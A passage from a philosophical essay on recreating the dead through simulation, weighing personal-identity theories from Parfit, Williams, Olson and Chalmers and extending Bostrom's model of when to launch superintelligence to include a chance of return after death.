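Posthumans might also recreate people out of curiosity about their own history. Turchin and Chernyakov mention an AI that does so only to get an accurate simulation of its past. This motive is the least promising for the dead, because a historian could learn just as much without giving anyone an afterlife. The historian might be content with simulated crowds who behaved like Londoners of 1700 but didn't match any real people.

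A commenter on Cannell's post suggested a more self-interested reason, which is that people who rescue the dead can reasonably expect later civilisations to rescue them. Their choice would not cause later civilisations to do anything, but if those civilisations reason in the same way, it is evidence that they will make the same choice.

This would appeal most to people who still expect to die, since a posthuman with backups on several planets has much less need of rescue. The argument also weakens towards the end of the chain, because the last civilisation able to recreate anyone has no successor to rescue it and so has no selfish reason to help. If the civilisation before it can foresee that, it loses its selfish reason too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier one. The argument works only if nobody knows who will be last, or if some of the civilisations also care about the dead.

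### Cost and the alternative of new people

Cannell estimates that recreating history up to 2012 would take about a hundred billion virtual brains. He expects to save computing power by simulating only what people could observe, as video games do. Turchin thinks that the resources of a single solar system would be enough. Neither estimate establishes how many failed attempts the search would involve. If the simulators had to run each life a thousand times, they would need about a thousand times as much computation.

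The same computers could instead run new people, who would have happy lives from the start and require no historical research. Turchin answers that society does not treat existing people as replaceable, since it cares for terminally ill patients even though creating healthy babies would be cheaper.

But the patient already exists and has interests whatever anyone decides. A critic of Cannell argued that the simulators would instead be choosing between two kinds of new mind, one modelled on someone who had lived and one with a better design. On the person-affecting view, Turchin's answer works if the recreated person would be the same person who died. On the impersonal view, the dead have no special claim, and creating new people would usually be a better use of the computers.

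### Suffering inside the simulation

An accurate simulation of history would include its famines, wars and torture. If the simulated people are conscious, they would suffer all of it. Cannell replies that very few people would rather not exist than live as they do, and that a long, joyful afterlife could outweigh a short, painful life. That may be true of many lives, but it is hard to accept on behalf of a child who dies of burns at the age of four.

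Another commenter thought that repeating an experience exactly adds no suffering to the world, because the suffering has already happened. Bostrom, however, favours the view that two brains in identical states would have two experiences rather than one. The commenter's defence also covers only exact repetitions, and failed attempts would be different people with new suffering. If the simulators needed a thousand attempts to recreate one dead woman, they would create 999 other people and then have to decide whether to keep them alive.

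Turchin would leave unbearable pain out of the simulation and write only its effects into the person's mind. He acknowledges that an AI able to work out an experience's effects without simulating it might not need the simulation at all. Leaving out more of the pain also makes the recreated mind less accurate. He gives the example of someone who decides after a night of toothache whether to pay for a dental implant. The simulators could simulate the night and see what the person decides, or skip it and pick the decision at random.

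### People who cannot agree

The dead cannot consent to being recreated, or even to the much simpler imitations that already exist. O'Grady (2026), in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, reports on a Harvard panel that included Stacey Wales, whose family made an AI version of her dead brother to deliver a statement in court. He could not approve the words they gave him. A full recreation would also require simulators to reconstruct his private thoughts, and the recreated person would have to live with their mistakes.

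One person's permission would not be enough to recreate her life, because the simulation would also need her parents, colleagues and enemies, some of whom might have objected. Turchin suggests replacing people who refuse with unconscious characters that imitate them. That would protect them, but it would make the simulation less accurate wherever they had mattered to someone else. The simulation would also require deceiving everyone else in it, because people who knew they were living through a copy of 1912 would behave differently.

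Turchin's proposals for people who did not want to live are more troubling. He thinks future technology could solve most of their problems. In extreme cases, he would split the person in two, keep the part that wants to live and turn off the part that doesn't.

He also argues that a refusal shouldn't always be taken literally. If kind civilisations respect a person's refusal and cruel ones ignore it, refusing only makes it more likely that any civilisation that recreates her will be cruel. This gives her a reason to think carefully before refusing, but it is a poor reason to overrule her, because the same argument would justify overruling every refusal, even from someone who understood it and still wanted to be left alone.

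## Whether a recreated person would be you

Recreating a dead person would help her only if the recreated person were her. Suppose Anna dies in 2030, and in 2400 a later civilisation builds a mind with her memories. If that mind is Anna's, she has gained a second life. If it belongs to someone new who resembles her, Anna is still dead, and the newcomer's happiness does her no more good than a stranger's would. Some philosophers think the newcomer could have everything that gave Anna a selfish reason to care about her own future, even without being Anna.

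Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, uses billiard balls to explain the difference between being someone and being exactly like her. Two white balls are qualitatively identical, because they are exactly alike, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them. Painting one of them red changes how it looks, but it is still numerically the same ball. Anna's ordinary self-interest is in being numerically identical to somebody alive in 2400, even if she has changed a good deal by then.

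The recreated woman would feel sure that she was Anna, but her certainty wouldn't prove that she was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a machine that perfectly duplicates a person while she is briefly unconscious. Two people wake up in identical boxes with the same memories, and both are convinced that they are the original, though only one is.

### Five theories and three cases

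Anna might come back in three ways. Technicians might repair her own preserved brain. They might scan the brain and then, centuries after losing it, use the scan to build an exact copy from new matter or as a computer program. Or an AI might infer an approximate version of her mind from her letters, photographs and DNA. Whether any of these would be Anna depends on what makes someone the same person over time:

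- On the bodily view, in the version Parfit calls the physical criterion, a later person is Anna if and only if enough of Anna's brain to be the brain of a living person has continued to exist and is now that person's brain, without branching. Animalists hold instead that Anna is a biological organism and survives as long as that organism does.
- On the psychological view, a later person is Anna if and only if she is psychologically continuous with Anna, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched.
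- On the pattern view, Anna is a pattern of information and exists wherever something has that pattern.
- On the closest-continuer view, Anna survives as the later being most closely related to her, provided that the relation is close enough and no other being ties for first place.
- On the further-fact view, Anna's identity is something over and above every physical and psychological fact about her. The best-known candidate is a soul.

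Branching means that two or more later beings are related to Anna in the same way. A later person is psychologically connected to Anna if they remember Anna's experiences, carry out her intentions, or keep her beliefs, desires or character. Parfit calls these connections strong if, from one day to the next, there are at least half as many as nearly every actual person has. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. At eighty, Anna may remember nothing about being eight, but strong connections between each day and the next link her to her eight-year-old self.

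Philosophers who accept this view disagree about what must cause the continuity. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest version allows any cause.

| View | Anna's own brain, repaired | Exact copy from a scan | Approximate mind from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Yes if the brain is enough, doubtful if she is a whole organism | No | No |
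| Psychological | Yes | No on the narrow version, yes on the others | Only if the records supply enough connections and an unusual cause counts |
| Pattern | Yes | Yes | Only if a rough match counts as the same pattern |
| Closest continuer | Yes | Yes, if it has no equal or closer rival | Possibly, if it is close enough and has no rival |
| Further fact | Probably, but nobody could check | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |

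Repairing Anna's own brain has the widest support as a way of bringing back the same person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, finds it natural to compare this to waking from a long coma. The centuries in storage need not make her someone else. Parfit describes a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month and is still the same watch afterwards.

If Anna stored only her head, the usual animalist view implies that putting her brain into a new body would not bring her back. That body would get a new brain, much as a transplant patient gets a new liver. Some animalists reply that surgeons would have reduced the organism to a brain and then given it new parts, so Anna would survive.

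If technicians could only scan the preserved brain, the result would be a copy of her instead. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, calls brain preservation followed by uploading a cure for death, but on the bodily view it would not be one. Parfit mentions Christians who insisted on burial because they similarly believed that even God could make only a replica of someone who had been cremated.

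### Two copies

In the 1950s the philosopher Bernard Williams gave what became the classic argument against survival by copying. He imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with accurate memories of the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Williams argued that Charles is not Fawkes, because the same thing could also happen to Charles's brother Robert. The brothers are two people, so they could not both be Fawkes, and since neither would have the better claim, neither would be Fawkes. Williams added that Charles would not be Fawkes even without Robert, because Charles himself would be the same either way.

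The argument is a serious problem for the claim that a recreated person would be the original, because files are easy to copy. Two civilisations in different galaxies might each recreate Anna from the same archive without knowing about the other. If a person survives only when psychological continuity does not branch, neither woman is Anna, but either would have been Anna if the other civilisation had failed.

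Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, calls it arbitrary to rule that a person cannot survive branching. Under that rule, if Martians secretly scanned his brain and made a copy, he would cease to exist in the middle of a sentence, and a new person with his memories would finish it. On the closest-continuer view he would survive, because the man with his body would be a closer continuer than the copy. But two equally good recreations of a dead woman would still tie, so neither would be her.

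David Lewis avoided the ban by treating a person as a series of stages spread out in time. If two recreated Annas wake up in 2400, there were two people all along, and both survive. They shared every stage until 2030, like two roads that run together before they fork. A drawback of this view is that the number of people in Anna's kitchen in 2029 depends on what happens in distant galaxies centuries later.

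On the pattern view, there is only one Anna, present in both galaxies, just as *Moby-Dick* is one book with many copies. This is also hard to believe, since one of the women could be asleep while the other gives a speech.

Olson also imagines two societies that own the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died. The British society wants to question him about his work but thinks he has suffered enough for philosophy, so it decides to make only a replica. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract tourists. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan. If that brings Wittgenstein back, the British cannot make a mere replica, but Olson thinks there must be a difference between a person and a replica of him.

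Someone who believes a person can survive by being copied could accept this result. On this view, the British would bring Wittgenstein back whatever they intended, and they ought to worry about his feelings. This is strange but not contradictory, at least while only one society uses the scan. It also implies that a historian who ran an accurate enough simulation out of curiosity would resurrect people without meaning to.

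### Expecting torture

In 1970 Williams told one story in two ways. In the first, a machine will swap all the memories and character traits of two people. Beforehand, each must choose, selfishly, which body will be tortured afterwards and which will receive a large sum of money. It seems sensible for each to choose torture for her current body, because she expects to wake up in the other one. This supports the psychological view.

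In the second story, someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that he will first erase your memories, then that he will also give you a different character and invented memories, or memories copied from a real person. None of this reassures you, because you still expect to feel the pain. The same thing happens to one of the two bodies in the first story, but this time you fear what will happen to your own body, even though it will no longer have your memories or character.

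If that fear is justified, a copy of Anna's mind somewhere else is not Anna, however good the copy is. But people react in opposite ways to two versions of the same events, so at least one reaction must be mistaken. That should make people less confident in their reactions to recreation too.

Parfit imagined a series of operations. In the first, surgeons change nothing, and in the last, they destroy the patient and build a replica of Greta Garbo from new cells. In the operations between, they replace more and more of the patient's cells with Garbo's, so the patient's memories and character become more like Garbo's. It is hard to believe that replacing one more cell could make the difference between life and death. Parfit therefore thought that, for some operations in the middle, the question "Would it be me?" has no answer.

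According to *Parfit's Teletransporter Notes for November 20*, from a course at Pomona College, Williams thought it could not be indeterminate whether a person will have some future person's experiences, because nobody can make sense of that idea. In a 1971 article, Parfit suggested that when people imagine these cases, their feeling that there must be an answer might be only "the bafflement of our concern". A person can be desperate to know whether a future pain will be hers even if there is nothing more to know.

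### The teletransporter and the branch line

Parfit's best-known example is a machine for travelling to Mars. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body. A radio signal carries the information to Mars in three minutes, and a machine there builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the scanner's button and has the same shaving cut on his lip. Some people think this is the fastest way to travel, and others think it kills the traveller. An exact copy of Anna made in 2400 would be the same kind of case, with a delay of centuries instead of about an hour.

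In a later trip, a new scanner leaves Parfit's body intact but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks by video to his replica on Mars, who will live for another forty years. The replica promises to look after Parfit's family and finish his book. Parfit calls this the branch-line case. It seems clear that the replica is somebody else, since he feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. It is also natural to think Parfit's situation is almost as bad as ordinary death.

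He denies this. Parfit (1987) wrote that on his view the dying man should call his prospect "about as good as ordinary survival".

Parfit's argument is easiest to follow with two copies. Suppose that one copy of Anna would give her everything she wants from survival. Making a second copy doesn't change the first, who still has Anna's memories and carries out her plans. Even if branching means that neither copy is Anna, she loses nothing in her relation to the first copy. "How can a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. He concludes that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, which normally come with identity but can exist without it. Anna could then have a selfish reason to care about a recreated woman who was not Anna.

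The argument is strong against anyone who thinks that one copy is as good as survival. But it gives someone who regards even a single copy as death no reason to adopt that view, because she would see the second copy as just another person who isn't her.

Parfit disagrees with her, arguing that an unusual cause should not matter if the effect is the same. He compares copying to artificial eyes that send the right signals to the brain, which he thinks would be just as good as seeing even if using them did not strictly count as seeing. But people sometimes care where a thing came from. A widow who lost her wedding ring would not usually think an exact replacement just as good, and she might care even more whether a recreated husband was the original.

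A copy can also be out of date. If Anna was last scanned a week before her death, the recreated woman would have no memory of that week. On Parfit's view this is no worse than forgetting a week. Anna, in hospital after the scan, would probably find it hard to see it that way.

### A match by chance

A computer could also produce an exact copy of Anna's mind by chance, by filling a file with random bits. That mind would be Anna on the pattern view but not on the usual psychological view, on which a later person is connected to Anna only if Anna's mental states largely caused that person's.

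If a chance match were enough for survival, nobody would need to recreate the dead, because a large enough universe would probably contain minds exactly like theirs anyway. Few people who are afraid of dying would find that very comforting. Chalmers similarly says that if he had an exact twin with the same conscious states, and someone killed him but spared the twin, he would be dead.

The causal condition matters a lot for minds built from records. Parfit imagines a climber who is knocked unconscious just after his companion shouts something. The companion later tells him what the shout was, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. His impression is accurate, but it is not a memory, because it came from the conversation, not the shout.

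If Anna described her wedding in a letter, an AI recreating her could use the letter to give the new mind a memory of the day. A causal chain would run from the wedding to the letter to the memory, which might be enough on the wider versions of the psychological view. But if the letter did not mention the music and the AI guessed it correctly, that part of the memory would have no causal link to what Anna heard.

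Lucky guesses therefore make a recreation more like Anna without connecting it to her. Suppose her records contain 3% of the information that made her distinctive, and the AI guesses the other 97% correctly by chance. On the pattern view, she is back, but on the causal view, only the 3% from her records connects the new mind to her.

Turchin's scheme of cooperation between worlds that cannot communicate has the same weakness. Because the worlds have no causal link, it can bring back the dead only if a matching pattern is enough to make someone the same person.

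### Does what matters come in degrees?

If identity is what matters, it seems that a rough copy of Anna either is her or is not. But psychological connectedness can hold to any degree, so if that is what matters, a rough copy could give her part of what she wants. Parfit considers connectedness more important than continuity, both in theory and in practice.

People are only weakly connected to their own distant past. Parfit had few memories of any particular day twenty years earlier, though an unbroken chain of strong daily connections linked him to it. A rough recreation might have as many direct connections to Anna as she herself would have had after living several more decades, but it would lack the chain, because most of the connections would be lost at once. The two futures are equally good for her if only the number of connections matters, but the recreation is much worse if the chain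 matters too.

A small degree of connection may be worth nothing. Over sixty years of talking with Anna, her sister has picked up many of her stories, opinions and turns of phrase. Hardly anyone would say that Anna partly survives in her sister in a way that should matter to a selfish person. Someone who thinks survival comes in degrees could answer that the sister has a mind of her own, whereas the recreated mind would belong to no one else. But the AI would have to fill the gaps in what it knew about Anna, and much of what it added would be memories of a life nobody had lived.

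A degree of survival is also different from a probability of survival. If Anna has a 30% chance of full survival, she will end up either alive or dead. If a recreation with 30% of her psychological connections is certain, the result will be a woman who lacks most of what made Anna distinctive. Anna could reasonably value the chance of full survival much more than the certain recreation.

### Chalmers on rebuilding people from records

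Chalmers takes seriously the possibility of coming back through reconstructive uploading, in which a person is rebuilt from records. If a superintelligence rebuilt Einstein closely enough, an optimist would say that Einstein had woken from a long coma, and a pessimist would say that only a copy of him was alive.

A recreation in a computer would also have to be conscious. Chalmers argues that it could be. He imagines surgeons gradually replacing a person's neurons with chips that do the same job. If chips could not support consciousness, her experience would either vanish when one tiny part was replaced or fade away while she kept behaving normally and noticed nothing wrong. He finds both unlikely. His argument supports the claim that an accurate simulation of Anna's brain would be conscious, but not the claim that it would be Anna.

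He gives an argument for each side of the identity question. The pessimistic argument begins with a scan that creates a digital Dave without harming the biological Dave's brain. The biological Dave is still there afterwards, so the digital Dave seems to be somebody else. Destroying the biological Dave would not seem to change who the digital one is, so a destructive scan would kill Dave.

The optimistic argument begins with a thought experiment in which 1% of Dave's brain is replaced with artificial parts each month for a hundred months. It is hard to believe that any single replacement would kill him, so the person with a wholly artificial brain at the end should still be Dave. If so, he should also survive if the process takes hours, minutes or seconds, and perhaps if it is instantaneous.

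Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before agreeing to a destructive scan. He is fairly confident only about the gradual method, which requires a living brain or one that technicians have revived. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages are what carry a person's identity from brain to computer, and that someone rebuilt from letters three centuries after death would not go through them.

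Chalmers therefore thinks that people's views about reconstruction should usually follow their views about ordinary copying. That seems right for an accurate reconstruction, but even someone who thinks people can survive copying would need to ask whether a rough reconstruction preserves enough of the person. Chalmers plans to write about the subject in the hope that later civilisations will reconstruct him.

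### Olson's case against becoming a computer person

Olson is willing to suppose that a computer could house a conscious person, but he denies that a human being could become that person.

His main argument is that human beings are material things. A material thing can change all its parts gradually, as living bodies do, but it cannot survive changing them all at once. A telegraph cannot send a stone, a shoe or a dog, because it moves information and leaves the matter behind. A brain scan likewise moves information into a computer and leaves the brain behind, whether or not the scan destroys it.

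The argument applies equally to a flesh-and-blood copy of Anna made from new atoms, but not to repairing her own preserved brain.

Transhumanists often reply that a person is a pattern and not a material thing. Olson answers that a pattern is a kind of property, like a colour or an arrangement of chairs. Rearranging the chairs gives them a new pattern, but the old pattern does not change. People change when they fall asleep and wake up, so a person could at most be a thing that has a pattern. Saying that a person has a pattern does not explain how that person could get into a computer.

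He thinks Lewis's theory of stages offers the best defence. On that theory, Anna's stages until 2030 and the computer's stages from 2400 make up a single object. But so do your stages until midnight and a neighbour's afterwards, and that object's survival would be no comfort if someone were going to shoot you at dawn. So Anna still needs a reason to care about the computer's stages.

Olson tests whether copying preserves what matters by imagining that kidnappers scan his brain without harming it and create a computer person with his memories. They will torture either the computer person or the man with his body, and he may choose which. Even if he were completely selfish, he would far rather they tortured the computer person. If copying preserved what matters, he says, he ought to be indifferent.

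The example shows that a copy matters less to Olson than his living body does. It is weaker evidence about the dead, who have no living body alongside the copy. If Olson were going to die tonight and the kidnappers were going to torture the computer person tomorrow, he might still feel nothing, but many people would be more frightened than in his version. He replies that what matters cannot depend on whether somebody else also exists, and he knows of no philosopher who thinks it does. But he is not very confident about his conclusion, and admits that he may be wrong about what is in his own interest.

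Olson's view of identity does not by itself settle whether Anna had a selfish reason to care about the woman in 2400. *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (Gurba 2023) reports that Olson and David Shoemaker think numerical identity is irrelevant to self-concern, though Gurba disagrees. If Olson and Shoemaker are right, Anna could have had such a reason even if she was an organism that died for ever in 2030.

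### The dilemma for transhumanists

Weir (2024) argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that transhumanists rely on two incompatible views of identity. They appeal to the ordinary fear of death and hope of survival to explain why people should want to become posthuman. Weir thinks this fear and hope make sense only if identity is a deep further fact, beyond psychological or physical continuity. But to explain how someone could survive in a computer, transhumanists say that identity is nothing more than such continuity. If Parfit is right, identity does not matter on this view.

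The same problem arises for recreation. If Anna is only a set of continuities, a later civilisation may be able to restore some of them, but she has less reason to care whether it does. She has every reason to care if she has a soul, but nobody knows whether that soul would return to a mind built in 2400. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligence could find out, but Weir doubts it, because no amount of computing can reveal where a soul has gone if all the physical and psychological evidence leaves the question open. Religious believers, by contrast, can trust God to bring them to the next world.

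Ernest Sosa defended the importance of survival with an analogy. Someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces should start valuing such solids, rather than stop loving cubes. Likewise, someone who learns that survival is just psychological continuity should start valuing continuity.

Weir replies with a different analogy. If someone values amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, it is reasonable for her to value it less.

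Which comparison is better depends on why people value survival. If they value it because they believe in a soul, amethyst is the better comparison. But many people who have never believed in souls still dread tomorrow's operation, and they do not seem to be making a mistake about magic. Weir could answer that they assume some deep further fact without noticing. That may be true of some of them, but the claim needs evidence.

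Mark Johnston defended ordinary self-concern differently. He accepted that identity is not what matters in bizarre cases such as branching, where it is reasonable to extend self-concern to the copies, but he denied that anything follows from this about ordinary life. Weir points out that transhumanists cannot rely on this argument, because they are planning for the bizarre cases.

Weir also argues that Lewis's theory doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Anna has two copies and someone later destroys one. On Lewis's theory, one of the two people who shared Anna's early life is then dead, even though someone psychologically continuous with Anna is still alive. So wanting continuity and wanting to survive are still different, as Lewis conceded.

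Transhumanists who believe in a further fact about identity could appeal to Chalmers's argument that a person would survive the gradual replacement of her neurons with chips. Weir objects that a person could probably survive having 1% of her brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Unlike Lego, chips do the work of neurons, but this difference helps only if doing the same work preserves identity, which the argument was supposed to prove.

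Finally, transhumanists could follow Parfit and value the continuities for their own sake. Weir accepts that this is coherent but expects it to appeal to few people. He would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. He adds that anyone who values the continuities should want as many of them as possible. This gives Anna a reason to prefer a preserved brain to a box of letters.

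The best reply to the dilemma is that it applies to everyone's future and not only to a recreated one.

If identity is only continuity, then only continuity connects Anna to herself next year. She may have less reason to care about being recreated than she thought, but she also has less reason to care about living to ninety, or for another thousand years. Death also becomes less terrible. Parfit wrote that his death seemed to disappear once he redescribed it as the end of certain connections. So the dilemma can weaken the case for wanting a long future of any kind without making a good copy worse than ordinary survival.

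*You Survive Teletransportation* takes a similar position, arguing that teletransportation does not differ from ordinary survival in any way that matters, so anyone who survives ordinary life would also survive teletransportation. But it allows that the same argument may leave people with little selfish reason to care about survival at all.

### What philosophers think

Surveys show no consensus. In 2009, 931 professional philosophers considered a teletransporter that rebuilds people from new matter. *Who Are You?* reports that 36% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death, with the rest giving other answers. Chalmers breaks the results down by theory:

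| View of personal identity | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 33% | 47% |

In a larger 2020 survey covering a wider range of philosophy departments, 40% of respondents chose death and 35% survival for the teletransporter. Philosophers were more pessimistic about uploading, with 54% choosing death and 27.5% survival when asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Doubts about whether a computer could be conscious may explain part of the gap, since the teletransporter produces a living brain.

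About 44% of the philosophers in the 2020 survey favoured a psychological view of identity. Far fewer thought a person would survive uploading, so some people who hold that view do not accept that a computer copy would be the same person. Neither survey asked about a mind inferred from records, which would usually be less accurate than an emulation and have a weaker causal link to the original brain. A philosopher who accepts survival through uploading could easily deny that such a mind would be the original person.

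## What recreation does to the case for delay

Someone who expects to die before a safe launch seems to have no selfish reason to want one. The hope of recreation, or of revival from a preserved brain, would give her a reason:

1. A civilisation that survives the singularity will be able to bring back people who died before it.
2. It will choose to do so.
3. If it brings you back, the result will count as your survival.
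4. If the launch kills everyone, nobody will bring you back.
5. A later launch is less likely to kill everyone.
6. You should therefore prefer a later, safer launch, even if you die before it happens.

### How strong are the premises?

Whether a later civilisation could bring someone back depends mostly on what she leaves behind. A well-preserved brain might be enough, but a box of letters would leave most of her mind to guesswork.

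The civilisation would also have to want to recreate past people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Time traveling refugees*, compares people who hope for revival to Ötzi, the 5,000-year-old man found frozen in the Alps. Scientists have studied Ötzi carefully, but Brooks suspects that if many such bodies had been found in glaciers, people might have buried a lot of them. "Ten thousand refugees are not ten thousand times as interesting," he writes. He thinks a later society might revive a few famous people who had died recently, but doubts that it would bother with the rest.

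This is a good objection if curiosity is the only motive, but people also act from love and a sense of justice. *Righting past wrongs by recovering past lives via simulation* suggests giving another life to past people, especially those whose lives were tragic and whose potential went unfulfilled. The people with the strongest claim to this often left the fewest records. For example, a child who died of plague in 1349 lost most of the life she could have had, and probably nobody wrote down her name.

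Love is most likely to lead people to recreate someone when the delay is short. If a woman dies in 2030 and a good launch follows in 2040, her children can ask for her to be recreated, but if the launch comes in 2230, nobody alive will have met her.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline* doubts that an approximate restoration would keep his first-person point of view, which is what he mainly cares about, though he would not mind losing quite a lot of information. He sees no reason to care more about a mind that works roughly like his than about one that works like somebody else he knows. He is more hopeful that stronger technology could revive a frozen brain.

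The fourth premise looks almost true by definition, but it assumes that only humanity or its successors would ever recreate us.

Even if all the premises are probably true, the conclusion doesn't automatically follow. Waiting makes a person more likely to need recreation, which is worse than staying alive unless it is certain to work. She has to weigh that added risk against the safety gained by waiting.

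### Adding the chance of return to the timing model

Bostrom's timing model has no term for c, the chance that someone who dies before a good launch will later return, which is equivalent to setting c to zero. The version below adds c. Bostrom has not proposed this extension.

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) × [e^(−m0·t) + c(1 − e^(−m0·t))]/m1

The first term is unchanged. The square brackets now contain a person's chance of living to the launch plus her chance of dying before it and returning. The model assumes that people who return get the same 1,400 years as people who never died.

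Write S for e^(−m0·t), her chance of still being alive at time t, and p for the catastrophe risk at that time. She should stop waiting when

m1 + r × p × [(1 − c) + c/S] = m0 × (1 − c) × (1 − p).

Recreation favours a longer wait in two ways. It reduces the right-hand side, because if she dies before the launch she loses only the share 1 − c of what she would otherwise lose. It also increases the left-hand side, because safety work helps her even if she has already died.

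The table gives the best waits for a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress. The last column shows how much life expectancy she would lose by waiting that long, rather than the optimal eight months, if c were actually zero.

| Return probability | Best wait | Catastrophe risk at launch | Expected years lost if nobody returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | 18.6% | 0 |
| 5% | 1.1 years | 17.8% | Less than 1 |
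| 25% | 3.2 years | 14.3% | 10 |
| 50% | 7.4 years | 9.2% | 57 |
| 75% | 16 years | 3.7% | 206 |
| 90% | 30 years | 0.8% | 447 |

A small chance of return adds only a few months to the delay. An even chance adds nearly seven years, and if return turns out to be impossible, she has given up about 5% of her life expectancy. Waiting 30 years in the hope of a 90% chance is a much bigger gamble, because she loses 40% of her life expectancy if nobody can return.

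One of Bostrom's readers thought it absurd to launch immediately at a 50% risk with 1% safety progress if a superintelligence probably could and would recover preserved minds. The extended model supports this only if c is above about 47%; otherwise an immediate launch is still best. At that threshold the best choice jumps to waiting for centuries, because safety work is so slow that nearly everyone now alive will die before it removes most of the risk, and further delay does not harm them once they are dead.

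That jump is unreliable because it depends on a dead person's chance of return staying the same for centuries. If c starts at 50% and each dead person's chance shrinks by just 1% a year, launching immediately is best again.

Recreation matters most to the old. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress, a ten-year wait cuts an American eighty-year-old's chance of living through the launch from 80% to 39%. Her overall chance of being alive afterwards is 66% if she has an even chance of being recreated, and 42% if that chance is 5%. A thirty-year-old would wait about two decades even without recreation, so she needs it much less.

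### How large could the chance be?

A dead person would return only if several things all happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that enough information about her survives, a 40% chance that a later civilisation then uses it, and a 25% chance that the resulting mind would be her. Her overall chance of returning is then 5%. If the three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 79% for the overall chance to reach 50%, and about 97% for it to reach 90%.

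Multiplying probabilities can also make recreation seem too unlikely. Almost anything looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps and gives each a cautious probability. The steps aren't independent either, since a civilisation that can infer a mind from scraps of evidence is probably better than we are at finding them. But it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that a person who leaves only ordinary records has an even chance of being recreated, when philosophers disagree about whether even a perfect copy would be the same person.

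The chance may also fall as the delay grows, because records and memories disappear. Suppose that c is 50% for someone who dies on the day of the launch, and that each year between death and launch reduces it by 1%. The best wait in the table then falls from 7.4 years to 6.7. If each year reduces it by 5%, the best wait is 5.1 years. The loss of records and memories therefore weakens the case for waiting a few years only to a limited extent, but it defeats the case for waiting centuries.

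If someone discounts future life by the time she experiences, a long gap before her return does not reduce its value to her. A person who died in 2030 and woke in 2400 would not experience the centuries between. Discounting by calendar time could make her return almost worthless, since at 3% a year, a year of life in 2400 counts for less than a fifty-thousandth as much as a year in 2030. Experienced time seems the better measure of her self-interest, for the same reason that a patient does not value her recovery less because she will be unconscious for the operation.

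### What the dead have at stake

If people can return after death, a failed launch harms the living and also takes away the only chance of return for everyone who has already died. Another of Bostrom's readers pointed out that if someone could find the dead by simulating history, the calculation would have to include everyone who ever lived.

*Resurrection through simulation* puts the number of people who have died at about a hundred billion, or roughly twelve for each person now alive. If each of them had a 5% chance of return, a good launch would bring back five billion on average. Most of the dead lived long ago and left almost nothing behind, so 0.5% might be a more reasonable guess, or even too generous. That would still be 500 million people.

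Delay does not harm the dead as long as their traces last, because they cannot die again while they wait. Including them in the person-affecting view therefore favours caution. If people who die from now on have a 5% chance of being recreated, the best wait is 1.1 years when only the living are counted. It rises to 1.6 years when the people already dead are included with a 0.5% chance each, and to 5.5 years when they have a 5% chance each.

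At a 20% risk, safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year raises the dead's chance of return by about 2.6% a year in relative terms. If their traces fade faster than that, however, even the dead are better off with an immediate launch. Saving archives and recording old people's memories would reduce how much the dead lose from a delay, and would be worth doing for other reasons too.

All this depends on the recreated people being the same people who died. If they would be new people with the memories of the dead, a bad launch would not make the dead any worse off.

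The possibility of recreating people who are already dead adds nothing to a living person's selfish reasons for or against delay. A woman who cares only about herself will consider whether she could be recreated, but not whether a medieval farmer could be. If she wants her dead parents back, however, she has a reason to wait, which conflicts with her wish to save relatives who are still alive.

### If return were nearly certain

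The argument may seem to have implausible implications. If c were 99%, a person who died before the launch would lose only 1% of her expected future. She would have little reason to take her medicine, and murdering her would do her very little harm.

Ray Kurzweil comes close to accepting the premise. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has said that dying before 2029 "would be a setback", and that he would leave instructions for robots to sort through his belongings and scan his frozen corpse. But he famously takes dozens of supplements a day, which suggests that he regards death as more than a setback.

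The conclusion is absurd because the argument assumes that she is almost certain to return, not because of the argument's structure. If her chance of returning is 5%, death is still 95% as bad for her as it would be with no chance of return, and she should certainly take her medicine. If return were as reliable as waking from an anaesthetic, it would be reasonable to fear death much less. Murder would still be wrong for other reasons, including the harm to the people left behind.

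Turchin considers a similar objection to his own proposals. If a later AI could recreate any possible mind by filling the gaps at random, fighting ageing, signing up for cryonics and keeping records might all seem pointless. He answers that nobody can be sure the method would work, so people should keep doing all three. The same uncertainty is a reason to stay alive.

When c is above about 97%, the extended model gives the strange result that waiting longer is always better, so there is no best launch date. She has so little to lose by dying that the ordinary year she gains from each year of waiting outweighs the danger. This happens because the model treats the later life as equally valuable whenever it starts. Someone impatient for a better life would eventually want the launch, however sure she was of returning.

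### If others could recreate us too

Extinction might not be final either. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would still have humanity's records, and might simulate people out of curiosity or because another civilisation wanted them recreated. Distant civilisations might also produce minds like ours by simulating enormous numbers of possible minds.

Write d for the chance that someone returns after a bad launch, whether the launch killed her or she had died earlier. A safer launch is then worth less to her, because failure is no longer the end. With a 20% starting risk, 10% safety progress and a return probability of 50% after a good launch, the best waits are:

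- 7.4 years if nobody returns after a bad launch
- 4.5 years if d is 25%
- about one year if d is also 50%

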